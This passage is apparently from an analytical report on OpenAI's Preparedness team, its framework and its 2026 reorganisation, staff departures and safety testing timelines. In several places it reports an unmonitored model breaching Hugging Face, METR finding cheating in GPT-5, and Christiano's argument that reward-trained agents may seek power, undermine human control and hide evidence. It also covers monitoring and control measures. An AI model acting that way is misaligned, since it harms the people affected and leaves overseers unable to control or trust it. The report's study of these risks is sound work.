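| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Leads their development | The staff who run them, though the SAG can request more evidence |
| Whether a model is High | Guides the interpretation of the results | The SAG, whose advice leadership can reject |
| Safeguards | Oversees their design | The SAG judges whether they are sufficient, and the chief executive can accept the remaining risk |
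| Release | Makes sure that test results inform the decision | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule |
| The framework itself | Refines it as new risks appear | Leadership, on the SAG's advice |

Like Madry, the new head would therefore have considerable control over the evidence but very little over the decisions based on it. For the hypothetical model M, a Head of Preparedness could have planned the trial with biology students without waiting for the SAG to request it, and could have argued that the result meant M should be rated High. If the SAG or Altman disagreed, the head could not hold up the release. SiliconANGLE listed setting risk thresholds among the duties, which overstates the role's authority. The closest duty in the listing is refining the framework, and leadership must approve any change.

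Test results would also compete with other considerations. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety*, a listing for another job in the same department, describes a safety review that combines contributions from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff. OpenAI wanted the tests for dangerous capabilities to keep pace with "rapid product cycles", and it looked for a head of Preparedness who could deliver good work on tight timelines. This is reasonable, since a test that finishes after the release comes too late to prevent anything. But the listing for the head of Preparedness doesn't specify what the head could do if the tests needed more time than the schedule allowed.

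The listing also did not mention direct access to the board or protection from dismissal. The job was "at-will", so OpenAI could end it at any time, and the company could change the holder's pay based on its own results and other factors. OpenAI's other job listings include the same terms, but they matter more here because this employee might have to advise against a profitable release, and much would then depend on whether Altman listened.

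### Altman's post and the question of mental health

Altman called the job critical. He warned that it would be stressful and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately" (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). He thought OpenAI already had a strong foundation for measuring what its models could do, but now needed a more nuanced understanding of how people could abuse those abilities and how to limit the damage, both in its products and in the world.

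Altman wrote that models were getting so good at computer security that they were starting to find critical vulnerabilities, and he wanted someone who could help defenders use this ability while keeping it from attackers. He wanted similar help with releasing biological capabilities and with making sure that systems able to improve themselves were safe to run. The Preparedness Framework tracks these three categories. But Altman also wrote that the possible effect of models on mental health was something "we saw a preview of in 2025" (Athrappully, 2025, *OpenAI Looking to Hire ‘Head of Preparedness’ to Tackle AI Dangers*).

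The framework deals with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but mental health harms can come from ordinary use of a product already on sale, as when a user sinks into a delusion while talking to ChatGPT. These harms also require different methods to detect. The Preparedness team can test a model's hacking ability before release by giving it something to attack, but harm to a user may develop over a long conversation. OpenAI had admitted in August that its safety features could "degrade" in such conversations, according to Rogelberg.

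If the job included mental health, a small team set up to prepare for possible future disasters would also have to deal with injuries that had already happened, some of them the subject of lawsuits. I expect the lawsuits would take up most of its time. There is a reasonable case for giving one person both problems, since a moderate harm to very many users can add up to a severe one, but the job would be different from the one Madry and Quiñonero Candela had held.

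The listing mentions mental health once, among the benefits for staff. It gives cyber and biology as examples of the major risk areas. Another OpenAI vacancy, *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, described the team's task as identifying, tracking and preparing for catastrophic risks. Persuasion was probably the closest the framework had ever come to mental health, and OpenAI had removed it in April. The company was dealing with users' wellbeing by other means, including an eight-person advisory council and research grants, both of which Rogelberg mentions.

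Following Altman's post, Rogelberg and The Decoder's *OpenAI seeks new "Head of Preparedness" for AI risks* both presented mental health as part of the job. Altman was more likely acknowledging a subject that was in the news, though their reading is understandable because a chief executive can give an employee duties that weren't in the advertisement. The passages the press quoted from his and Scandinaro's February posts announcing the appointment don't mention mental health.

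### Why OpenAI was hiring

Some outlets took the search as a sign that OpenAI cared more about safety. Business Today's *$5,55,000 plus equity* (2025) described the company as deepening its focus on safety systems, and CIOL (2025) thought the pay showed how central safety had become. The evidence for this is weak. The salary mainly shows what OpenAI thought it would have to pay, and although the listing called Preparedness "a major priority", the company had gone since April without naming anyone to lead it.

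Mint connected the search to criticism from former staff and to lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. OpenAI faced several wrongful-death suits that year, and Rogelberg cites a *New York Times* investigation that found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. The suits may well explain why Altman brought up mental health, but they explain the vacancy poorly because OpenAI's listing did not mention the harm they concerned. The criticism from former staff is a better explanation because some of it was about catastrophic risk, but nobody at OpenAI has said that it prompted the search.

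Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* linked the job to competition, citing the framework's clause on releases by rivals. The new head would help maintain the framework and so might influence how the company used that clause. Quartz joked that the advertisement could be a sign of a maturing industry, or of one hiring someone to stand closer to "the blast radius".

The simplest and best-supported explanation is that OpenAI was belatedly filling an empty post. The company had good reason to fill it earlier. In June 2025, Heidecke told Axios that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the level at which they could help people with little scientific training make biological weapons (Fortune, 2025). As far as is publicly known, OpenAI did not advertise for a Head of Preparedness then. It did so in December, the same month it warned that some upcoming models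 could also be High in cybersecurity. The warning probably explains the timing, because High models in two areas meant a lot more work on safeguards. OpenAI might also have been looking privately for months before publishing the listing.

OpenAI created the position of head of Preparedness along with the team in October 2023, when *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring* named Madry as the team's leader. Some later reports treated the position as new. The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* stated that OpenAI had introduced it in late 2025, but said a few paragraphs later that Scandinaro was replacing Madry. The article also described the new head as leading the whole Safety Systems team, which was Heidecke's job.

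Rogelberg and Mint noted that the job was not new but left out Quiñonero Candela, which makes Madry appear to be the last person to hold it. That would mean the post had been empty for 17 months by December 2025. The actual gap was about half as long, though it came after two heads had left the post in less than a year.

### Dylan Scandinaro

Scandinaro was appointed on Tuesday, 3 February 2026, 47 days after the date on the listing. Mint gives the date as 4 February, probably because of the time difference with India. Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role" and wrote that he would sleep better that night. He added that OpenAI would be working with "extremely powerful models soon" and would need safeguards to match. Scandinaro wrote that the potential benefits of AI were great, but so were "the risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and that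 there was a lot to do and little time to do it.

Mint, citing Scandinaro's LinkedIn profile, reported that he had been a member of the technical staff at Anthropic since May 2025. Before that he spent almost three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic (computer-generated) training data for the Gemini models. He had also worked at Palantir, Unity Technologies and Everyday Robots.

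His record in safety was shorter than some of the coverage implied. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* called him a veteran, but he had been at Anthropic for about nine months. Tang wrote, more carefully, that he had been listed as a member of an AI safety team there. OpenAI had asked for deep technical expertise in machine learning, safety, evaluations, security or a related field, and for experience leading technical teams or cross-departmental projects. A product manager who had worked on training data and then on safety could meet both requirements. Mint's account of his career does not show that he had run tests for dangerous capabilities before, although his work at Anthropic may have included them.

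Outsiders saw Scandinaro's time at Anthropic as part of his appeal. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* noted that former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Tang that Anthropic's work on guardrails had helped it win business customers. OpenAI therefore also had a commercial reason to hire from Anthropic, though not necessarily its main one.

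Altman also wrote that he looked forward to working with Scandinaro "very closely to make the changes we will need across our entire company". This suggested a much broader role than the listing, in which the new head leads a small team and has to persuade everyone else. If Altman meant it, Scandinaro would have had more influence than the formal rules gave him. But Altman did not list the changes, so it is hard to check whether OpenAI made them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that researchers were questioning the future of long-term work at OpenAI, as internal projects struggled to compete with ChatGPT for computing power and approvals. A Head of Preparedness would also need computing power and approvals, which OpenAI had not promised in the listing.

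### His first months

There is little public record of what Scandinaro did in the job. Two days after announcing his appointment, OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, so he can't have had much to do with that rating.

The best evidence of the team's direction while he ran it comes from its job advertisements. In December, OpenAI had mentioned misalignment and deception only as areas in which experience would be "nice to have". By June the team was recruiting a researcher to work full time on loss of control, in preparation for recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build better successors with little human help. The researcher might, for example:

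- design monitoring that still works when models are more capable than the people checking them;
- search large amounts of real user traffic automatically for the worst misbehaviour;
- prepare for a time when a model's written reasoning no longer reveals what it is doing;
- build prototypes of ways to verify that companies or countries are keeping to a future agreement on AI safety.

This was more than the framework required, since only a High rating in the cyber category triggers safeguards against the model acting on its own. Scandinaro may have brought this emphasis with him, though sandbagging and undermining safeguards were already research subjects in the framework before he arrived.

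A second vacancy, OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, was online in July and offered $325,000 for working out how misuse or loss of control could lead to extreme harm. The threat modeler would also help the rest of the company understand why and when an expensive safeguard was worth having, and would work with the "Bio and Cyber Leads" on the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI therefore appears to have had separate leaders for bio and cyber before it reorganised the team at the end of July.

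Scandinaro ran Preparedness for about five months, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but by August Scandinaro had moved to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement, which his team had been hiring for in June.

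## The 2026 reorganisation and the dispute over whether Preparedness was disbanded

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, left. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, the same day it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested, because they give similar descriptions of how OpenAI now does the work.

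### Safety moves under research

WIRED reported on Friday 10 July that Heidecke had told staff he was leaving. WIRED had also seen a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarises. Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, and made her vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke.

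Preparedness was part of Safety Systems, so it came under Glaese too. The SAG was still responsible for reviewing its findings, but testers who found problems with a model now had a senior manager who was also responsible for research. The size of this change depends on whom Heidecke had reported to, which is unclear.

Chen explained the merger by writing that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had shortened greatly, and that safety work was harder to coordinate than ever. He told WIRED that the merger would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* presents the argument for the merger, which is that a safety team brought in at the end of development can find problems, but only after other people have made most of the decisions that caused them.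 Critics cited by The Next Web say that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

Chen's argument is stronger for safeguards than for tests. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests gains a lot from working alongside the people who train the rest of it. Testers also gain, because they see the model sooner. But their results are only useful if they are willing to report findings that disrupt their managers' schedule, and shorter release cycles make that harder.

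Gizmodo compared running safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. It offered a generous reading, that the industry is immature and the points at which a model needs safety work keep changing, and a darker one, that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster. It found no direct evidence for the darker reading. Gizmodo's account fairly summarised what outsiders knew in July.

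### The report and the denial

The Financial Times had published its story by the morning of Monday 17 August, when Engadget covered it. According to TNW and the Italian news agency Adnkronos, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness and given its responsibilities, including bio and cyber, to senior staff in existing teams. It also reported that Dylan Scandinaro, the team's head since February, was staying at the company to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, gave the reported reason as "streamlining", a word TNW attributed to the company.

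TNW had not asked OpenAI for comment before it published, and later said it should have. On 18 August a spokesperson told TNW that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI gave the same statement to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), so it was probably prepared in advance. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when TNW added the denial.

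| | Financial Times, as others relayed it | OpenAI's spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the team exists | OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | OpenAI has not disbanded it |
| Who does the work | Senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for areas such as bio and cyber | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement |
| Whom they report to | Not given | Saachi Jain, "our head of safety" |
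| Scandinaro | Moved to the implications of self-improving AI | Not mentioned |

In both accounts, the work is divided by subject under separate leaders, and TNW noted that this arrangement "is not in dispute". OpenAI rejected the word "disbanded" but did not claim that Preparedness still had its own head.

Judging by its July advertisement for a threat modeler, OpenAI probably already had bio and cyber leads while Scandinaro was in charge. The company may therefore have removed only the layer of management above them and had the leads report directly to Jain. In that case the denial is literally true and "disbanded" is too strong, though Preparedness had still lost its dedicated head for the second time in about sixteen months. Alternatively, OpenAI may have moved the testers themselves into different teams, with three leads who share a manager and little else. "Disbanded" would then be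 a reasonable word. Knowing whom an ordinary member of the Preparedness team worked for in June and in August would settle the matter, but neither account covers that.

Scandinaro's new job may also be less of a departure from Preparedness than it first appeared. He went to work on self-improving AI, and AI self-improvement is one of OpenAI's three areas. He could be leading that area, which would mean he now runs a third of his old team. Nobody has said so, however, and his new work could equally be research with no part in testing models for release. TNW called it a narrower brief than his old one, and probably a harder one. Adnkronos pointed out that self-improvement was among the scenarios OpenAI had created Preparedness to anticipate.

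### What would make Preparedness a team

Whether Preparedness is still a team matters mainly because a team, unlike three separate specialists, can have (1) one person who answers for all of the evidence, (2) a budget and computing power that nobody else can use, and (3) a view across the different risks.

Jain is the one person in charge, but she is responsible for all of Safety Systems, as Lilian Weng was in the summer of 2024. Jain's title was also unclear. Chen made her interim head of Safety Systems in July, and five weeks later the spokesperson called her "head of safety". OpenAI may have made the appointment permanent, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title. OpenAI appears not to have named a new Head of Preparedness in the following months, and Madry's return in October did not fill the post.

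OpenAI has not published a budget or headcount for Preparedness, so outsiders can't check either figure. These figures matter partly because Superalignment had trouble getting computing power. Thorough tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive, and a lead who has to borrow people and computing power from a group with other work will probably run fewer of them.

The view across risks is the hardest thing to replace. Suppose OpenAI has a model, M, that is rated High in biology, and releases it because a monitor catches anyone who asks for help with a pathogen. The cyber lead then finds that M is fairly good at breaking into protected systems, though still below High. Each result is acceptable by itself, but together they raise the possibility that M could tamper with the monitor that made the biology result acceptable. The 2025 framework does not require OpenAI to test for this at every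 release, so someone has to notice the connection between the two results.

After July, Jain and the SAG were the ones in a position to notice. Sandhini Agarwal, who was leading the SAG in spring 2025, also left OpenAI in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). She may have stopped leading the SAG before then, since its chair rotates. Still, within about a month the head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness and a recent leader of the SAG had left or changed jobs. They were three of the people most likely to have seen all the evidence on a single model.

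There is some evidence that the work continued after the reported disbanding. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI based this on evaluations from "the past few days" and on expert assessments, so about a week after the reported disbanding its testers were still producing results and its leaders were acting on them. This is decent evidence that the work continued in cybersecurity, where a single lead has everything needed to judge the model and where the whole company was paying attention after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. It is weaker evidence for biology, and barely any evidence for risks that fall between two leads.

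TNW made a similar concession. It also gave the best argument for splitting the team, which is that warnings sent to a central risk group can be filed and forgotten, while analysts who sit with the engineers can get something changed. Its proposed test was whether OpenAI announces the next pause itself or someone else discovers it.

### The other departures and the share sale

Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment and then become chief futurist, resigned four days before Gizmodo wrote about Heidecke. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August after less than a year. She was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide. Axios mentioned the exits of the heads of ethics and safety and the chief futurist alongside two business departures from the second week of August, although Achiam and Heidecke had left a month earlier.

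Many people with no connection to safety also left. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, gave up her full-time post in July because of a chronic illness. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced their departures in August. TNW cites a Business Insider count of twelve executives gone in 2026. One Axios source called the departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership, although it is unclear whether this person meant the safety staff. With so many senior people leaving, the departure of a few safety leaders is weak evidence of a campaign against safety.

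OpenAI was also preparing to go public and had confidentially filed for a listing by July, according to The Next Web (TNW). Altman had told staff to cut "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and several outlets reported the Preparedness story in that context. The connection is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. TNW found that nobody appeared to have lost a job in the reorganisation, so it can't have saved much money. ETV Bharat also reported that the listing, which could value the company at up to $1 trillion, might not happen until 2027. A simpler explanation is that Glaese and Jain had been in charge for three weeks by the end of July, and new managers often reorganise their teams.

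Departures continued in the autumn. David Robinson, the safety transparency lead, explained his in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he had written the safety reports for 12 launches and thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He criticised OpenAI's habits more than its structure. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his argument that OpenAI fixes problems once they emerge, which guarantees failures, and that it should learn redundancy from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. He thought he should have stayed and fought for this, but that the company's pace made it nearly impossible. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

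Later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, reportedly by sharing it with an outside AI safety organisation, and of a further breach of trust. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. The three believe their safety advocacy was the real reason. OpenAI did not say publicly what the further breach was, so outsiders can't weigh the two accounts. Mowshowitz thinks the firings will make staff more cautious about speaking, whichever account is true. This caution matters more when testers and model builders share a manager, because the arrangement Chen described relies on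 staff voicing disagreement internally.

### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked this to Astra's possible Critical rating and to the breach of Hugging Face by another unreleased model. OpenAI wrote that day in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

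The 2025 framework bases its safeguards on a model's rating, so they do not address a model under test whose abilities OpenAI has underestimated. This is what happened in the Hugging Face breach. Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The replacement rule that Constantin describes applies without waiting for a rating. OpenAI now runs classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of something worrying. This uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, a GPT-5.6 model, and since 7 August has applied it whenever Astra uses tools. Using that much extra computing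 power on its most valuable training runs is a commitment to safety that is hard to fake, although OpenAI made it only after the accident.

Constantin also wrote that most of the framework dates to December 2023, which understates how much the second version changed. Mainly the decision-making process survives from 2023, with the SAG advising and the chief executive deciding. OpenAI has not said whether the rewrite will change that process.

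It is also unclear who is rewriting the framework. The Head of Preparedness had been responsible for refining it, but by August OpenAI had nobody in that role, so the work presumably fell to Jain, the SAG or somebody in Chen's organisation.

OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by mid-November. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical under the framework and linked to the April 2025 version, so OpenAI judged its first Critical model by rules it had said two weeks earlier it was replacing. Between 7 October and 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed an updated Model Spec, a post on detecting misalignment and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, but no new framework. Three months is not long for such a document, since the second version came out sixteen months after the first, but OpenAI was not handling a Critical model when it wrote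 the second version.

The Preparedness Framework is also harder to replace than it used to be. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators on 28 May, it described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach, so a change to one may require a change to the other. The governance document has chapters on who is responsible for managing risk and how the company approves changes. Its headings include loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is close to persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

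### Safety cases and Paul Christiano

In September OpenAI made a proposal on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Under the framework, staff look for a listed danger and add safeguards if they find it. A safety case requires the developer to show why the system is acceptable, and missing evidence counts against it. For M, somebody would have to argue that the monitor works, that M can't tamper with it, and that no third route to the pathogen is left open. This might be a good remedy for splitting the work by subject, because the argument can only be finished by considering the biology and cyber results together. But the author needs access to all the results, and the reader must be free to reject the argument. A company can also write a persuasive case for a decision it has already made.

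On 9 September, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and he stressed that his decision neither endorsed nor criticised its practices.

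The first part of Christiano's argument is about speed. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, and Christiano's own guess ran from several months to several years. Once AI research is automated, better algorithms produce more and better automated researchers, which find better algorithms. He thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. If the loop is that strong, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

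The second part is that developers train agents to maximise reward, which could teach the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide the evidence. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility. Very fast progress would make the problem harder to solve and failure more harmful.

In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warned that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. A constant 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so he expects the risk to rise to roughly 6% in each of the last two years.

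Christiano's appointment partly makes up for the board's loss of its monthly report in 2025. The SSC now has to know what to request, and an alignment specialist is much more likely to ask for the right test result than a director from another field. But he can't run the test himself, and the committee still depends on Jain's staff to produce its information and on leadership to provide it. He also shares the board's power to reverse a release with the other directors.

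He seems to have recognised the limits of relying on people like himself. He wrote that the world should judge OpenAI, and every other developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The outside assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November are a small step towards judging it that way. OpenAI's protocols for them cover disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and the publication of findings.

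## What was tested, released and held back under each arrangement

OpenAI changed who ran its catastrophic-risk testing four times between July 2024 and July 2026. If those changes weakened the work, the company's releases should show signs such as shorter tests, late or missing system cards, or ratings lower than the evidence supported. The table groups the main releases by who was in charge when each came out. Staff may have done much of the testing for a release under the previous arrangement, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out just after Scandinaro's appointment.

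| In charge | Main releases and their ratings | Testing time reported | Main criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, to July 2024 | GPT-4o (May 2024): Medium | A week or nine days, depending on the source | Rushed tests; a disputed persuasion score |
| Quiñonero Candela, to spring 2025 | o1 (September 2024), Deep Research and GPT-4.5 (February 2025): Medium or lower, as the 2023 rules required | "Days", down from months; one outside tester got GPT-4.5 a week before release | Staff objections to o1; Deep Research released before its system card |
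| No named head, to February 2026 | GPT-4.1 (April 2025): no system card. o3 (April): below High. ChatGPT agent (July) and GPT-5 (August): High in biology. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November): below High in cybersecurity | Two to three weeks for one outside tester | No system card for GPT-4.1 |
| Scandinaro, to July 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (February) and GPT-5.6: High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 (April) | Eight days for one outside tester of GPT-5.5 | Alleged breach of the framework and of California law; the Hugging Face incident |
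| Separate leads under Jain, from August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (September): Critical in cybersecurity. GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved | No comparable figure | Claims that OpenAI should have stopped development sooner |

### How long the tests took

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big launch under the Preparedness Framework. The *Washington Post*, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that testers compressed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the *Post*'s three anonymous sources. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported that testing took nine days and that people worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety teams pleaded for more time. Murati, then the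 chief technology officer, had sometimes delayed launches for them, but this time she said the date could not move. OpenAI wanted to show GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's developer conference.

A spokesperson told the *Post* that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", but that the launch had been stressful and the company would allow more time in future. An anonymous member of the Preparedness team said the team had begun rehearsing a few weeks earlier and had human evaluators standing by in several cities. In April it had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He thought a week was enough, but said the team had told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

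The fallback was a good idea because it let executives keep their launch date without releasing the risky version. But it only works if the tests are finished in time, and the accounts conflict on this. The team member said the tests were finished in time, but a source told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI had not fully completed or verified its safety testing by the launch, and that the safety team's approval was preliminary.

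The same source said that a researcher later found signs that GPT-4o should have been rated High for persuasion, which would have barred its release. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw, that Medium was the right rating, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. That record of use is weak evidence for the rating, because a model that shifted people's opinions would cause little visible harm. The flaw may well have been real, but OpenAI wanted to sell the model and also decided which test to believe, so outsiders have to take its word for the rating.

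The complaints about o1, four months later, were vaguer. According to Kahn and colleagues, some staff thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release, and Altman pushed it out quickly to impress investors during a funding round. Replying for OpenAI, two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, said the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safeguards. It is hard to tell how many of the objections were about catastrophic risk rather than an unfinished product.

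In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some tests got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced.

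GPT-4's six months of testing is a harsh standard for comparison, because OpenAI released that model before it had a Preparedness team, and an update to a familiar model needs less testing than a new generation. The short testing times reported are still believable, since METR received a version of GPT-4.5 only a week before its release in February 2025. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that GPT-4.5 did not significantly increase risk.

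Outside testers then got more time, at least for a while. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the figures from system cards and METR's reports. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, receiving its first version on 10 July and reaching preliminary results by 1 August, six days before the release. It had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. For o3, OpenAI reported that METR had 15 days and METR reported three weeks, which agree if OpenAI was counting working days. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had eight days with GPT-5.5.

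The longest of these testing periods came when OpenAI had no publicly named Head of Preparedness, and one of the shortest came when it had one. This comparison is limited because each figure covers one outside tester, the testers study different subjects (autonomy for METR, biology for SecureBio), and none of the figures measures how long OpenAI's own staff spent on a model.

The information testers can see matters as much as the time they have. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its GPT-5 evaluation as a big step forward. METR used an AI system to check GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and found many cases of cheating but none that suggested a strategy of underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR was partly praising its own work, and it was not entirely free to criticise.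 For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR rated that model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5.

### Late and missing system cards

In early 2025, around the time Quiñonero Candela was leaving, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, weeks before it published a safety report on it. OpenAI called the product a frontier model in that report. Obsolete pointed out the delay but did not quote a reply from the company.

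On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The company said the model outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming, according to TechCrunch's report as carried by AllSides (2025). A spokesperson said it would not get a separate card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". CyberScoop later reported two rules behind this answer. The second Preparedness Framework covers a release only if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. And in a 2023 governance post, OpenAI had said it would prioritise safety testing only for models more powerful than the industry's frontier.

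The framework's rule is sensible, provided somebody checked that GPT-4.1 had no such chance, but OpenAI published the framework the day after it released the model. The 2023 rule is much worse because it would excuse any strong model released shortly after a rival's stronger one. Both rules concern whether to test a model, but the complaint was that OpenAI had published nothing. The company had committed at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish results for its frontier models, so what it had to publish depended heavily on who decided which models counted as frontier.

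The vacancy at Preparedness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Google had no reported vacancy of this kind, yet in mid-April it still had not released a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model. According to Obsolete, Fortune had reported the week before that this broke Google's voluntary commitments. Two competitors skipped the same step within weeks of each other, which suggests that the pace of competition mattered more than either company's staffing.

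### The first High ratings

In July 2025, three months into the period without a named head, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for its user. It was the company's first deployment at the High level in biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI then treated the whole GPT-5 series as High in biology too. These ratings are decent evidence that the process still worked, because a High rating costs the company money by requiring it to build safeguards that sometimes block legitimate customers. The evidence is weaker than it would otherwise be because Heidecke had told the press in June to expect these ratings, so a lower one would have needed explaining.

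In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable in cybersecurity but short of a High rating. It also rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough.

OpenAI considers a model High only if it passes three sets of tests. One uses professional-level hacking contests, another measures how reliably the model finds flaws in web applications, and the third requires it to carry out a whole operation on a simulated network. A model that passes all three may still fall short of High, because the simulated networks lack the active defences of a real target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, solving 12 of 15 scenarios on the simulated networks, against 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. However, Irregular, a security lab that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage operations.

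OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, because it could not rule that level out. Altman was more definite on X, calling it the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The company's cautious wording is more accurate, and OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a possibility. Expert testers had also spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the new safeguards, using earlier models. They found weaknesses, which OpenAI promised to fix but did not consider a reason to delay the release.

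### The alleged breach over GPT-5.3-Codex

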